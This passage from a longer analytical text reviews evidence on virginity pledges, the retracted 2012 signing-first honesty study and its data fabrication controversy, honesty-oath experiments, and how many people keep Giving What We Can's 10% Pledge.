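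Rewording can't fully explain this, however, because about half of those who reported a pledge in 1995 denied it in 1996, when the question was the same. Rosenbaum found a similar share in an earlier study, published in 2006. Some may have misread the question in one of the two years, since survey answers about the past are often unreliable. Brückner and Bearman found that answers about pledging were more consistent than those about ever having smoked, but less consistent than those about having been expelled from school.

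Teenagers who had broken the pledge seem to have been more likely to deny it. Brückner and Bearman counted 777 people who had reported a pledge consistently and 1,622 who had reported one and later denied it. In the consistent group, 61% had sex before marriage, or before the last interview if they were still single, compared with 79% of those who denied their pledge. These figures suggest that about 73% of the pledgers who had sex before marriage had at some point denied pledging, compared with about 53% of those who did not have sex before marriage. The comparison is rough, partly because the consistent group includes people who first reported a pledge in 2001 and had no later interview in which to deny it.

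The denials distort any estimate of how many pledgers kept their promise. By 2001, 39% of the consistent pledgers had kept it, either by remaining virgins or by waiting until marriage. Including the deniers lowers the figure to about 27%. Even this isn't exact, because people who have already had sex can also pledge to abstain from then on, and they made up 11% of all pledgers.

In an editorial in the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, Fortenberry (2005) gives a third figure, which makes pledgers look much worse: 88% of those who had had sex did so before marriage. This is true of the consistent pledgers, but it leaves out those still abstaining, who had kept the pledge most strictly. None of these percentages measures the effect of pledging. Among people who had never reported a pledge, 90% had sex before marriage or the last interview, and Rosenbaum's matching suggests that most of the gap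 between that figure and the pledgers' figures comes from differences in who chose to pledge.

### After a broken pledge

Breaking a pledge could leave a teenager worse off than never pledging. Bearman and Brückner found little sign of the guilt that critics feared. Teenagers in most groups lost some self-esteem after first having sex, but pledgers lost no more than others. The same was true of symptoms of depression. Neither scale measures guilt directly, but the results don't support the idea that breaking the pledge caused much distress.

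There is more evidence that pledgers took fewer precautions. Among 1,329 non-black teenagers who first had sex between the 1995 and 1996 interviews, the odds of using contraception that first time were about a third lower for pledgers. Bearman and Brückner find this unsurprising because it is hard to promise abstinence while carrying a condom. In the 2001 interviews, about 60% of people who had never pledged said they had used a condom the first time they had sex, compared with about 55% of pledgers.

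Researchers disagree about whether the difference in contraceptive use lasts. In Rosenbaum's study, unmarried pledgers who had had sex were 10.6 percentage points less likely than matched non-pledgers to have always used condoms in the past year, and 8.6 points more likely never to have used them. But the two groups were about equally likely to have used one the last time they had sex. Brückner and Bearman found no difference in condom use at most recent sex or over the past year, and Martino and colleagues found no link between pledging and condom use. In *Adolescent Virginity Pledges and Risky Sexual Behaviors*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also concluded that any difference in contraceptive use disappears soon after first sex.

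Rosenbaum's finding deserves weight because she compared pledgers with the most similar non-pledgers, but it isn't conclusive. Even after matching, the two groups differed slightly in their attitudes to birth control, mostly in ways that would predict less use among pledgers. Before pledging, 18.0% of the pledgers thought a partner wouldn't agree to birth control, compared with 13.7% of their matches, and slightly more of the pledgers thought birth control was morally wrong. These small differences are unlikely to explain all of the 10-point gap in condom use, but they may explain some of it. This comparison also included only the 154 pledgers and 393 matches who had had sex, and matching the full groups doesn't guarantee that these smaller groups were alike. There is therefore fairly good evidence that pledgers take fewer precautions at first sex, but it is uncertain whether the reduction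 lasts.

The sharpest public dispute was about sexually transmitted diseases. Brückner and Bearman analyzed urine samples from the 2001 interviews, when participants were 18 to 24. Of those who had never pledged, 6.9% had chlamydia, gonorrhea or trichomoniasis, compared with 6.4% of pledgers who had denied pledging and 4.6% of consistent pledgers. These differences were not statistically significant. They had expected pledgers to do better, because pledgers had fewer partners (an average of 1.5 instead of 2.4 among men) and had been sexually active for fewer years. In *After the promise*, they suggest that pledgers lost this advantage by using condoms less at first sex and by getting tested less often, since undetected infections can last longer. Among sexually active women, 30% of those who had never pledged had been tested in the past year, compared with 19% of consistent pledgers.

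Johnson and Rector (2005) reanalyzed the survey at the Heritage Foundation. In *Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults*, they objected that Brückner and Bearman's study had not measured whether people had ever had a sexually transmitted disease, or had one as teenagers. If pledges delay sex by a year or two, they would prevent infections during those years. Brückner and Bearman had acknowledged that their data couldn't answer that question. In *Virginity Pledgers Have Lower STD Rates*, Rector and Johnson went further and claimed that pledgers had lower rates of disease.

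The urine tests are consistent with that claim but don't establish it. Consistent pledgers had an infection rate a third lower than people who had never pledged, roughly what their shorter sexual histories would predict. In Rosenbaum's matched comparison, 2.4% of pledgers had chlamydia, compared with 4.3% of nonpledgers, but the interval for the difference, −4.3 to 0.6 points, included zero. Fortenberry wrote that any protection had disappeared completely by young adulthood, but a nonsignificant difference can't prove that. The consistent pledgers are also partly selected for having kept their pledge, since people who broke it were more likely to deny having pledged. Even a real difference in disease could come from the traits that led them to pledge.

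Heritage's criticism was stronger on oral and anal sex. Brückner and Bearman had reported that 13% of consistent pledgers, but only about 2% of people who had never pledged, had had oral sex but never vaginal sex, which suggested that pledgers were substituting oral sex for vaginal sex. But pledgers were far more likely to still be virgins, so a larger share of them could fall into that category even if they had no more oral sex than anyone else. Heritage noted that the corresponding claim about anal sex concerned only 21 people in a sample of 14,116. Rosenbaum found no significant difference in either practice between pledgers and matched non-pledgers, and Martino and colleagues found none among teenagers who had remained virgins.

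Paik and colleagues revisited the question of harm by studying pregnancy outside marriage and infection with HPV, a common sexually transmitted virus, among girls and young women who had had sex. They noted that earlier research had found little evidence that pledge-breakers fared worse than sexually active people who had never pledged. Timing makes this comparison difficult. Someone who pledged and first had sex at 19 has had fewer years of risk by age 22 than someone who started at 17. If she also takes fewer precautions, and so faces a higher risk each year, the two effects can cancel out, in which case a comparison at a single age will show no harm.

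Any harm may also come from the teaching that accompanies the pledge. The original program paired it with a six-hour course, and a congressional review in 2004 found false information, mostly about contraception, in 11 of 13 federally funded abstinence programs. Rosenbaum suggests that participants learned to think condoms don't work. If so, a program could keep the pledge and drop the misinformation. Martino similarly recommends offering pledges to teenagers who want them and accurate lessons on birth control to everyone.

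## Signed honesty statements and the retracted study

Tax returns, insurance forms and expense claims often end with a line where people sign to confirm that what they wrote is true. These signatures are easier to study than virginity pledges, because researchers can randomly assign who signs what and often check within minutes whether people told the truth. But the most famous study of them contained fabricated data, and its journal retracted it in 2021.

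The retracted study was *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They claimed that people cheat less when they sign a form before filling it in than when they sign it afterward. They argued that a signature at the top makes people think about honesty before they get the chance to lie. The claim also fits the commitment and consistency hypothesis, because signing at the top is a pledge to tell the truth, whereas signing at the bottom only vouches for answers already given.

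### Two laboratory studies and an insurance form

Study 1 took place at the University of North Carolina in 2010, with 101 participants. They had five minutes to solve 20 math puzzles and earned $1 for each one they said they solved. They threw their worksheets away before reporting a score, so lying seemed safe, but a code on each worksheet let the researchers look up the true score. Participants then filled in a mock tax form, stating their earnings and what they had spent travelling to the laboratory, and the researchers repaid part of those expenses. One group signed the form at the top, one signed at the bottom and one didn't sign.

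The reported effects were very large. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% exaggerated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. On average, people who signed at the bottom exaggerated by 3.94 puzzles and claimed $9.62 for travel, while those who signed at the top exaggerated by 0.77 puzzles and claimed $5.27. In Study 2, which used a similar task with 60 people, the reported effect was about half as large.

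Study 3 seemed to show that the idea worked outside the laboratory. An American car insurer sent customers a form asking for the current odometer reading of each car on their policy. The form included the sentence "I promise that the information I am providing is true", and customers were supposedly assigned at random to sign at the top or the bottom of the form. Customers had a reason to report low readings, because people who drive less pay lower premiums.

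The researchers subtracted each customer's previous odometer reading from the new one to get the miles driven. According to the paper, as quoted in Collins's *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed at the top had driven an average of 26,098 miles per car and those who signed at the bottom 23,671, a difference of about 10%. Nobody checked the odometers. The researchers took the higher figure as the more honest one because the two groups should have driven about equally far.

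The insurance study had 13,488 customers, which made the small laboratory results look much more reliable. Moving a signature line also costs almost nothing, and governments in several countries tried it.

### Six attempts to repeat the result

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Bazerman tried to extend the finding to online forms. After repeatedly finding no effect, they invited the other four original authors to help them repeat Study 1. All seven coauthored the resulting paper, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020).

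The first five experiments, with a total of 4,559 participants, were conceptual replications. In one, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, which earned them lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and those who didn't reported 14.48, so both groups cheated a little, by about the same amount. In the other four, people unscrambled words for money. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than the possible number had cheated.

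The sixth experiment was a preregistered direct replication of Study 1, with the same kind of puzzles and tax form. It had 1,235 participants, about 12 times as many as the original. The table shows how much signing first changed the amount of cheating, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less cheating.

| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of signing first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
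| 2012, Study 1 | 101 | Math puzzles | −1.05 (−1.55 to −0.53) |
| 2012, Study 2 | 60 | Math puzzles | −0.53 (−1.04 to −0.01) |
| 2012, Study 3 | 13,488 | Odometer readings | −0.20 (−0.23 to −0.16) |
| 2020, first | 444 | Die rolls | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.30) |
| 2020, second | 408 | Word puzzles | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) |
| 2020, third | 442 | Word puzzles | 0.05 (−0.14 to 0.24) |
| 2020, fourth | 743 | Word puzzles | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.10) |
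| 2020, fifth | 2,522 | Word puzzles | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) |
| 2020, direct replication | 1,235 | Math puzzles | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) |

(Kristal and colleagues print the last estimate with a minus sign, but their interval and significance tests imply a plus.)

None of the new experiments found an effect, and the direct replication rules out an effect close to the original one. The sixth experiment used an official-looking tax form, which answers at least the objection that people don't expect to sign a form about word puzzles, as in the first five. It may not answer the objection that lying carried no risk. A very small benefit remains possible. In the direct replication, the data were about 8 to 12 times as likely under no effect as under an alternative that allowed for large effects, but that comparison provides little evidence about an effect of, say, 0.05.

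The position of the signature doesn't matter, possibly because people can usually see the whole form before they start, so those who will sign at the bottom already know they'll have to vouch for their answers.

A British local authority also found no significant difference when it tested the same statement at the top and the bottom of real tax forms. Collins quotes an article by the replication team saying that a Canadian government spent thousands of dollars trying to change its tax forms while Whillans was advising it.

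Collins, writing after the fabrication came to light, argues that it distracts from a more ordinary failure, which is that practitioners treated an effect from small, noisy experiments as established fact. He thinks they should presume such findings are probably untrue until someone repeats them. That was good advice for the laboratory studies, which had about 30 people per group. It would have helped less with the insurance study, because that was a large field study and a careful reader in 2012 had fewer reasons to doubt it.

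### The insurance data

Kristal and colleagues, who ran the replication, found that the two groups in the old insurance data differed before the experiment began. Customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had an average of 75,035 miles on their cars, while those in the other group had 59,693. A gap that large would be practically impossible if this many customers had been assigned at random. The team suggested that the random assignment had failed or had never happened, and they posted the data online.

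Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a much worse problem. They published their analysis in 2021 with Data Colada, a blog where the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons examine published research. Their case has four parts.

They first looked at how many miles customers had driven. In real data, most people drive a moderate amount, and few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 115 customers had driven less than 500 miles, 134 had driven between 10,000 and 10,500, and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000. Nobody had driven more than 50,000, although 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000. A random number generator picking whole numbers from 0 to 50,000 would produce this pattern and an average of 25,000 miles. The average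 across the two groups in the published study was about 24,900.

The second clue was the lack of rounding in the new odometer readings. People often round long numbers when writing them by hand, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. The new readings ended in those digits no more often than expected by chance, so 17,500 was no more likely to appear than 17,498. For the new readings to be genuine, thousands of customers would all have had to copy their odometers exactly.

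The other two clues concerned the earlier readings. In the column for the first car, exactly half of the 13,488 numbers were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Each customer whose reading was in Calibri appeared to have a match in Cambria whose mileage was higher by less than 1,000 miles. For example, a customer with 60,000 miles in Calibri might match one with 60,412 in Cambria. The match held for every car on a policy, including all 22 pairs of customers with four cars. Data Colada simulated the data a million times under generous assumptions, and the two halves were never this similar by chance.

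Finally, the Calibri readings contained many round numbers and the Cambria readings didn't, as one would expect if someone had copied the Calibri rows and added a random number from 0 to 1,000 to each reading.

Data Colada concluded that someone had doubled the dataset by copying customer records and then invented all the new odometer readings. It didn't explain how that person produced the difference between the two groups. But these numbers can't support any conclusion about signatures, because the outcome data were made up.

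The file also doesn't show who did this. Ariely told Data Colada that he was the only author in touch with the insurer, so Data Colada listed three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. The file's properties listed Ariely as its creator. Mazar gave Data Colada an earlier version that Ariely had emailed to her in February 2011. In that version, the effect ran opposite to the hypothesis. According to Data Colada, Ariely told Mazar that he had accidentally switched the groups' labels while rewriting them, and she switched them back at his request.

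The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published its retraction notice on September 13, 2021.

### The data from Study 1

Two years later, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson alleged in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) that someone had also tampered with the data from the first laboratory study. Their evidence again came from the spreadsheet posted with the replication. Its rows were sorted by group and then by participant number, except that six neighboring rows were out of sequence and participant 49 appeared twice with the same age, sex and major. No way of sorting the file would produce that order, so they inferred that someone had changed it by hand.

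These eight rows were among the most extreme in their groups, and all of them supported the hypothesis. Careless editing would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Further evidence came from calcChain, a hidden list in the Excel file that records the order in which Excel calculates formulas. The list normally follows the order in which someone first entered the formulas, and moving a row doesn't change its place in the list. Researchers can therefore use it to see where a row used to be.

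The published file listed participant 7 in the sign-at-the-bottom group, but calcChain placed that row between the rows for participants 3 and 10, who were both in the group that signed nothing. The row would belong there if participant 7 had started in that group. Participant 12's row appeared to have moved from the sign-at-the-bottom group to the sign-at-the-top group. Five of the six out-of-sequence rows seemed to have changed groups. The sixth had moved within its own group, which wouldn't have affected the result. Simonsohn and colleagues say they can't explain every oddity in the list.

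A comparison with an earlier copy of the data soon strengthened the case. Harvard, where Gino had become a professor, had hired a forensic firm, whose findings became public as exhibits in a lawsuit Gino filed. *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023), a later Data Colada post, summarizes them. The firm compared the published data with a file from the research assistant who had worked on the study. It could match only 90 of the 101 published rows by participant and group, and all eight participant numbers the blog had flagged were among the other 11 rows. The firm also reported that 52% of responses contained entries modified "without apparent cause". The effects were stronger in the published file than in the assistant's.

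Simonsohn and colleagues also wrote that they suspected Study 2 was fake, but their post didn't present evidence for that. Even if its data were sound, Study 2 would be weak support for the claim because it had only 60 people and an interval that almost reached zero.

### Responses, investigations and court rulings

None of the five authors disputes that someone fabricated the insurance data, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Fraudulent Data Raise Questions on Duke Researcher* (2021), which summarizes reporting by *Science*. Ariely, a professor at Duke University, acknowledged that only he had handled the earliest known version of the file but emphatically denied making up the data. He said the insurance company had collected the data and that he no longer had records that could show what went wrong.

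Duke has not published any findings. In January 2024, Ariely said a confidential university investigation had concluded that the data were false but that he hadn't knowingly falsified them. This comes from a report in Duke's student newspaper, quoted by the blog Instapundit. A Duke spokesperson declined to provide information about the investigation, so Ariely's account of it remains unconfirmed.

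Ariely had a second paper retracted in September 2026, when *Psychological Science* withdrew his 2002 study with Klaus Wertenbroch on deadlines and procrastination. The retraction followed a failed replication and two Data Colada posts alleging tampering, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026) reports Ariely's response that the surviving records and his memory aren't enough to explain the anomalies. The paper was the source of the claim, discussed earlier and cited by Giné and colleagues, that 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines. It should no longer count as evidence that people readily accept binding commitments.

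Gino denies any misconduct. She has said that research assistants, or an unknown person with access to her data, could have been responsible, according to The Hindu's *What the dismissal of Gino defamation lawsuit means for science*. Her co-authors Bazerman and Mazar say that she took part in collecting the data for the two laboratory studies and that they themselves never had the raw data. Ariely says he doesn't know whether she took part. These three statements appear in *Paper #100* from Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators describe who handled the data in their joint papers.

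Harvard rejected that defense. According to The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, the university told the journal that someone had altered the data in a way that changed the significance of the results and made the study invalid. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure over this and other papers.

The dispute over Study 1 now partly concerns a second file. In 2023, Gino said she had found the correct dataset, which matched the published results, and that Harvard had investigated the wrong one. Harvard alleges that she fabricated this file and backdated it. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, describes a report by Julian Ackert, a forensic analyst hired by Harvard. Ackert found the file on a 2024 copy of Gino's work laptop but not on a 2021 copy. He concluded that someone had copied it from a USB drive in September 2023 and manually set its date to July 2010.

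According to Ackert's timeline, the research assistant emailed Gino results for 98 participants on Friday, July 16, 2010. Gino saved the file on Saturday evening, and on Sunday afternoon she sent her co-authors results based on 101 participants, with many values changed. Simonsohn argues that this left too little time for anyone else to have altered the original data. In a sworn statement, Gino called Harvard's allegations false. She said that the disputed file was genuine and that she had found it among materials from her former office.

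The courts haven't settled who altered the data. Gino sued Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers for $25 million in 2023. In September 2024, a federal judge, Myong Joun, dismissed her claims against the bloggers, holding that she was a public figure and hadn't shown malice (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). In November 2026, he ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims. He found that Harvard had a substantial basis for its decision but stressed that he wasn't ruling on whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

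Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider her claim that Harvard had broken her contract. She argues that he applied the wrong legal standard and that most of the allegations, including those about the 2012 paper, fell outside Harvard's six-year time limit. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that Harvard's defamation counterclaim over the disputed file is still pending, as is its request for sanctions over evidence it says she destroyed.

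Who was responsible has little bearing on whether signatures make people honest. The insurance data are false, and the published data from Study 1 differ from the assistant's file in ways that favor the hypothesis. The six later experiments are the best available evidence on where to put a signature, and they found no benefit from putting it first.

### Signing first and signing at all

Both groups in the insurance study signed the same promise, one at the top of the form and the other at the bottom, so even genuine data could have shown only whether the placement mattered. If signing made both groups more honest by the same amount, comparing them would show no difference. Kristal and colleagues say their results don't apply to honor codes, oaths or honesty statements in general.

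They had little evidence on whether signing works better than not signing. In their die-rolling experiment, people who signed first reported totals no lower than people who didn't sign, but that was one experiment with a low rate of cheating. Shu and colleagues also found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, but that comparison came from Study 1 and so shares its problems.

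Tax authorities have had mixed results from adding a signature. An American government added one at the start of a form that had none and reported that the median vendor declared more sales, but it published no further statistics. In Guatemala, adding a signature before the tax form didn't raise payments. Taxpayers there already signed at the end, so that trial tested the effect of a second signature.

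### Promising honesty and being loyal to people

A larger body of research compares people who take an oath with people who don't. Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues searched 19,544 articles for experiments that varied some form of social commitment and measured actual dishonesty, such as lying about a die roll for money. Their preprint, *Committed Dishonesty*, combines 226 effects from 91 articles, with 40,972 participants in 23 countries.

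Across all of these experiments, commitment made no clear difference because two opposite effects roughly canceled out. Oaths and pledges to follow a norm raised honesty by 0.27 standard deviations (interval 0.16 to 0.38), while commitment to other individuals or to a group lowered it by 0.22 (interval 0.14 to 0.29). If half of people would report honestly without an oath, an effect of 0.27 would raise that share to about 63%.

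Zickfeld and colleagues found evidence of some publication bias across the effects they combined, so the true benefit of oaths is probably smaller than their average suggests. Correcting for the bias could remove much of that average, as with commitments to protect the climate. Several of the best-known researchers in honesty research have also had papers retracted over the integrity of their data, and a meta-analysis can't correct for invented data.

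The negative effect of loyalty comes mostly from experiments in which people cheated together. In one type of experiment, two people both earned more if their reported die rolls matched, and they lied more than people who rolled alone. Zickfeld and colleagues discuss several explanations: partners can talk each other into cheating, share the blame, or learn from each other that cheating is normal. Persuasion can't fully explain the effect, because cheating also rose in some experiments where people couldn't communicate.

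Most of these participants never promised each other anything. The researchers assumed that working together or belonging to the same group made people feel committed, so we can't learn from the result what a pledge of loyalty does. Still, people often have both kinds of commitment at once. An employee who has signed a code of conduct may discover that her team is hiding a defect, and then keeping her promise means letting down people she works with every day. The two averages are similar in size, but they come from different experiments, so we can't use them to predict which commitment people would keep.

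### Which oaths work

The average of 0.27 also combines many different oaths, which might ask people to sign "I will be honest" or to swear on their honor. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), by Zickfeld and other colleagues, compared 21 oaths in a single trial. A panel of 44 researchers had proposed and selected the oaths. The trial recruited 21,506 people online in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned them to one of the oaths or to no oath. Participants then played a game in which they could make more money by evading a tax.

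Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion, which implies that people who took no oath evaded a little under a fifth of the tax.

This trial is much better evidence for honesty oaths than the 2012 paper was, even before anyone questioned that paper's data. Its groups averaged nearly 1,000 people, compared with about 30 in the old laboratory studies, and its effects were plausible in size. But the result for the best oath is probably somewhat inflated, since the top result among 21 tends to reflect luck as well as a real effect. The trial also doesn't prove that the other 11 oaths were useless. An oath that raised compliance by 3 points could easily have missed statistical significance, even if its true effect was close to that of an oath that reached it.

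Neither researchers nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, though the researchers came closer. Anyone drafting a pledge should therefore be wary of choosing the wording by intuition. It would be better to test a few versions against each other and against no pledge. The test should count everyone asked to pledge, including those who decline, because wording can also change who agrees, as it did in the "I swear" experiments described earlier.

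In experiments like these, people typically swear the oath minutes before they face the temptation, and the oath covers one task with a small amount of money at stake. The oath may work partly by reminding people that the task is a test of honesty. A reminder could work just as well when someone is about to fill in a tax form, but it would do little for a promise that has to be kept years later, such as the oath that bankers in some countries swear about how they will do their jobs.

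## How many people keep long-term giving pledges

The best-documented long-term giving pledge is the 10% Pledge, run by the organization Giving What We Can. People who sign promise to give at least 10% of their income for life to charities the organization considers highly effective. Their average age at signing is about 30, and nearly 10,000 people had signed by mid-2025.

Giving What We Can encourages pledgers to log their donations on its website but doesn't require it. Most of the evidence on retention is therefore the recording rate, the share of pledgers who log any donation in a year. This rate misses unlogged gifts, and it counts a pledger as active even if she logs only a single $20 gift. The organization said in 2025 that it had no reliable estimate of how many people were fulfilling the pledge.

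### The first estimates

A 2014 analysis by Giving What We Can found that each year 1.7% of members left and another 4.7% stopped reporting their donations. If both rates had held, 72% of members would still have been active after five years and 52% after ten.

The method made silent members hard to detect. Staff asked members about their giving once a year and counted someone as silent only after two years without an answer. Membership was growing quickly, so many members had joined too recently to count as silent. Staff had also worked harder than before to reach people who didn't reply at first. An earlier survey's estimate that only 65–70% of members were still giving within two years of joining mostly reflected how many had answered the survey.

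Staff once compared members' reports with the donor records of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity many members supported. Members had left out gifts at least as often as they had overstated them. This suggests that those who reported weren't generally exaggerating their giving, but it doesn't show whether members who didn't report were still giving.

For its 2015 evaluation, Giving What We Can assumed that giving would fall by 5% a year. Critics thought this was too optimistic, based on pledgers' answers to surveys of the effective altruism movement, and Giving What We Can says it agreed with them at the time.

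The 2018 edition of that survey asked people how much they had given in 2017. The research organization Rethink Priorities analyzed the responses and found that the median pledger gave 7.22% of their income, so more than half of the pledgers in the sample fell short of 10%. Unlike the recording rate, this comparison measures donations against the amount promised.

The figure could be too high, because only 1,891 of the 2,607 people in the sample provided donation data, and those who had given little may have been less willing to answer. It could also be too low, because some pledgers may have signed only in 2018, after making their 2017 donations. We also can't tell from a median of 7.22% whether the people below 10% narrowly missed the target or gave nothing.

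### How average giving hid the people who stopped

In 2023, Giving What We Can published an evaluation covering 2020 to 2022. Surprisingly, the average recorded donation per pledger seemed to rise with each year after signing, even when pledgers who recorded nothing were counted as having given nothing. Yet the share of pledgers who recorded any donations fell over time, toward about 30%.

Total recorded giving can rise even as fewer pledgers record donations, if those who continue give more. Suppose 60 of 100 pledgers log $5,000 each in their first year, and several years later only 30 log anything, but they log $11,000 each. The recorded total has risen from $300,000 to $330,000, although half of the donors have stopped recording.

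The total amount donated is a poor guide to how many people keep their pledges, especially when a few people give most of the money, though a charity that needs money can reasonably care most about the total. In the 2020–2022 data, less than 1% of donors gave half of all recorded donations. Partly for this reason, the researchers left the ten largest pledge donors out of their model. Even without them, one wealthy person giving much more in a year could make up for dozens of ordinary pledgers who had stopped.

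Jeff Kaufman, whose wife had once been president of Giving What We Can, questioned the evaluation in the comments on it. He plotted the recording rate for each year's new pledgers and saw no point where it levelled off. Among people at least five years past their pledge, it was still falling by about 2% a year. He thought even that figure was too optimistic because it left out everyone who had pledged since 2015, and the rate for those later groups was falling by perhaps 5% a year as it neared 30%. Giving What We Can accepted that there was no clear plateau but replied that its model didn't rely on one, because larger donations from the people who stayed had so far made up for those who stopped.

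### The 2025 model

Two years later, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) reversed the finding that average giving held steady. Whitfield, who worked for the organization, had more years of data and estimated separately how many pledgers recorded a donation and how much those pledgers gave.

Whitfield left out people who had pledged between 2009 and 2012 because their donations had grown over time and later groups hadn't followed the same pattern. Among people who pledged from 2020 to 2023 and recorded a donation, the average amount barely changed from year to year, so he treated it as a constant $8,491 a year in 2024 dollars. Since the number of donors was falling, average giving per pledger had to fall as well.

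Whitfield described the recording rate with this formula:

P(t) = c + (y₀ − c)(1 − r)^t

P(t) is the share of pledgers who record a donation t years after their first year. He estimated that 59.4% record one in the first year (y₀). That share then falls toward a floor of 27.8% (c), and the gap between the two shrinks by 48% each year (r).

In the first year, the rate is 31.6 percentage points above the floor of 27.8%. A year later, 52% of that gap remains, or 16.4 points, so the rate is about 44% (27.8 + 16.4). The table shows the same calculation for later years, alongside the share who would still have been active at the 2014 rates.

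| Years after the first | Recording rate in the 2025 model | Still active at the 2014 rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 94% |
| 2 | 36% | 88% |
| 5 | 29% | 72% |
| 10 | 28% | 52% |

The two columns measure different things because the 2014 analysis counted people as active until they had been silent for two years. The 43-point gap after five years is still too wide to justify continuing to use the 2014 figures.

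Much of the shortfall occurs in the first year, when about 41 of every 100 pledgers record no donations. The share recording donations then falls by 15 percentage points in the second year and by another 15 over the following four. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Giving What We Can's summary of the evaluation, had earlier found that 35.2% of pledgers had never logged a donation by February 2023. His count included people who had made only a temporary trial pledge, but excluding everyone who had signed since the start of 2022 hardly changed the percentage. Many of the people missing from the records therefore seem never to have started recording, much as most of the one-off donation pledges in Copenhagen were never paid.

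The model doesn't follow individuals, so the 29% who record a donation after five years could include people who skipped earlier years. Someone might log a gift in year one, skip year two while studying, and return in year three. The share who have recorded a donation every year is therefore at most 29%.

### Twenty-five years of extrapolation

Whitfield's estimate of lifetime giving assumes that people give from age 30 until they retire at 65. Adding up the recording rates over those 35 years gives 10.4, so the average pledger would record a donation in about 10 of them. At $8,491 for each year with a recorded donation, lifetime recorded donations come to about $88,000. He then adds 14% for gifts that pledgers don't record, which brings the total to about $100,000.

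But he had only about ten years of data, and just 3.4 of the 10.4 years fall within the first ten. Two-thirds of the estimate therefore depends on the recording rate staying at the floor for another 25 years. If the rate instead fell by 5% a year after the tenth year, as Kaufman thought it might be doing among recent pledgers, lifetime recorded donations would be about $62,000. If it fell by 2% a year, they would be about $75,000.

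The floor's standard error, less than one percentage point, describes how closely the curve fits the first ten years. It doesn't include the risk that the curve has the wrong shape later on, and Whitfield says he didn't rigorously compare the curve with other shapes. The floor also depends mostly on people who pledged around 2013 or soon after, because only they can supply data for the tenth year, and recent pledgers may behave differently. Whitfield notes that older groups' donations grew over time, and he assumes that any such growth would roughly cancel out a further drop in the number of donors.

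The records have another flaw that makes retention look better than it is. Pledgers can enter a recurring donation on the website, which until recently kept counting it every year unless they cancelled the entry. Someone who started a monthly gift in 2018 and stopped in 2020 could still appear as an active donor in 2023. A preliminary analysis suggested that correcting this could cut estimated lifetime recorded donations by 20% or more.

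In June 2026, Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reported that pledgers stop giving sooner than it had previously estimated, so the recording rates in the table are probably too high. It also found that those who stay give more over time, which partly restores the 2023 finding. The two changes roughly offset each other, leaving the estimate of lifetime giving at about $100,000. A donor deciding whether to fund the organization could treat the two models as nearly equivalent, but they give different estimates of how many people keep giving.

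In the same evaluation, people who had first taken a trial pledge, which lasts for a limited time, were much more likely to keep giving once they took the 10% Pledge. The trial may help by letting people adjust their budgets to giving. The pattern could also arise because people who find the trial too expensive can let it end and never take the 10% Pledge. In Whitfield's data, only about 10% of trial pledges had led to a 10% Pledge. Either way, an organization that wants a high share of its pledges kept has reason to offer a trial first, but the result doesn't show that the trial makes anyone more generous.

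### Asking the people who went silent

About 65% of the people who had pledged before 2023 logged no donation in 2023. Some of them were surely giving, and Giving What We Can says many of its most engaged pledgers don't log their donations. Whitfield and his colleagues surveyed pledgers about the accuracy of their records to find out how common unlogged giving was.

About 10% of the silent pledgers in the sample answered, compared with 37% of everyone else. Of the 48 who did, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities in 2023, and 28 said they had given something. The average unrecorded amount across the group was about $4,500. If all the roughly 5,300 silent pledgers had given that much, almost $25 million in donations would have gone unrecorded in one year. By comparison, pledgers logged about $33 million a year in 2023 and 2024, excluding four people who each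 averaged more than $1 million a year.

Whitfield found this implausible and suspected that silent pledgers who were still giving had been more willing to answer. His team therefore tried again with 50 of the silent pledgers who had not answered the first survey, emailing all of them and also contacting 25 on LinkedIn. Six people reported how much they had donated to highly effective charities, and all six reported zero.

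If the two groups of respondents had been alike, chance would have produced a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But two more people answered the second survey without giving an amount. One had donated but wasn't sure how much had gone to highly effective charities. The other said that, as far as they knew, they had given to such charities. Whitfield left both out because their answers were too vague to classify. If both had given, the follow-up result would be six out of eight, and chance would produce a difference that large about 13% of the time.

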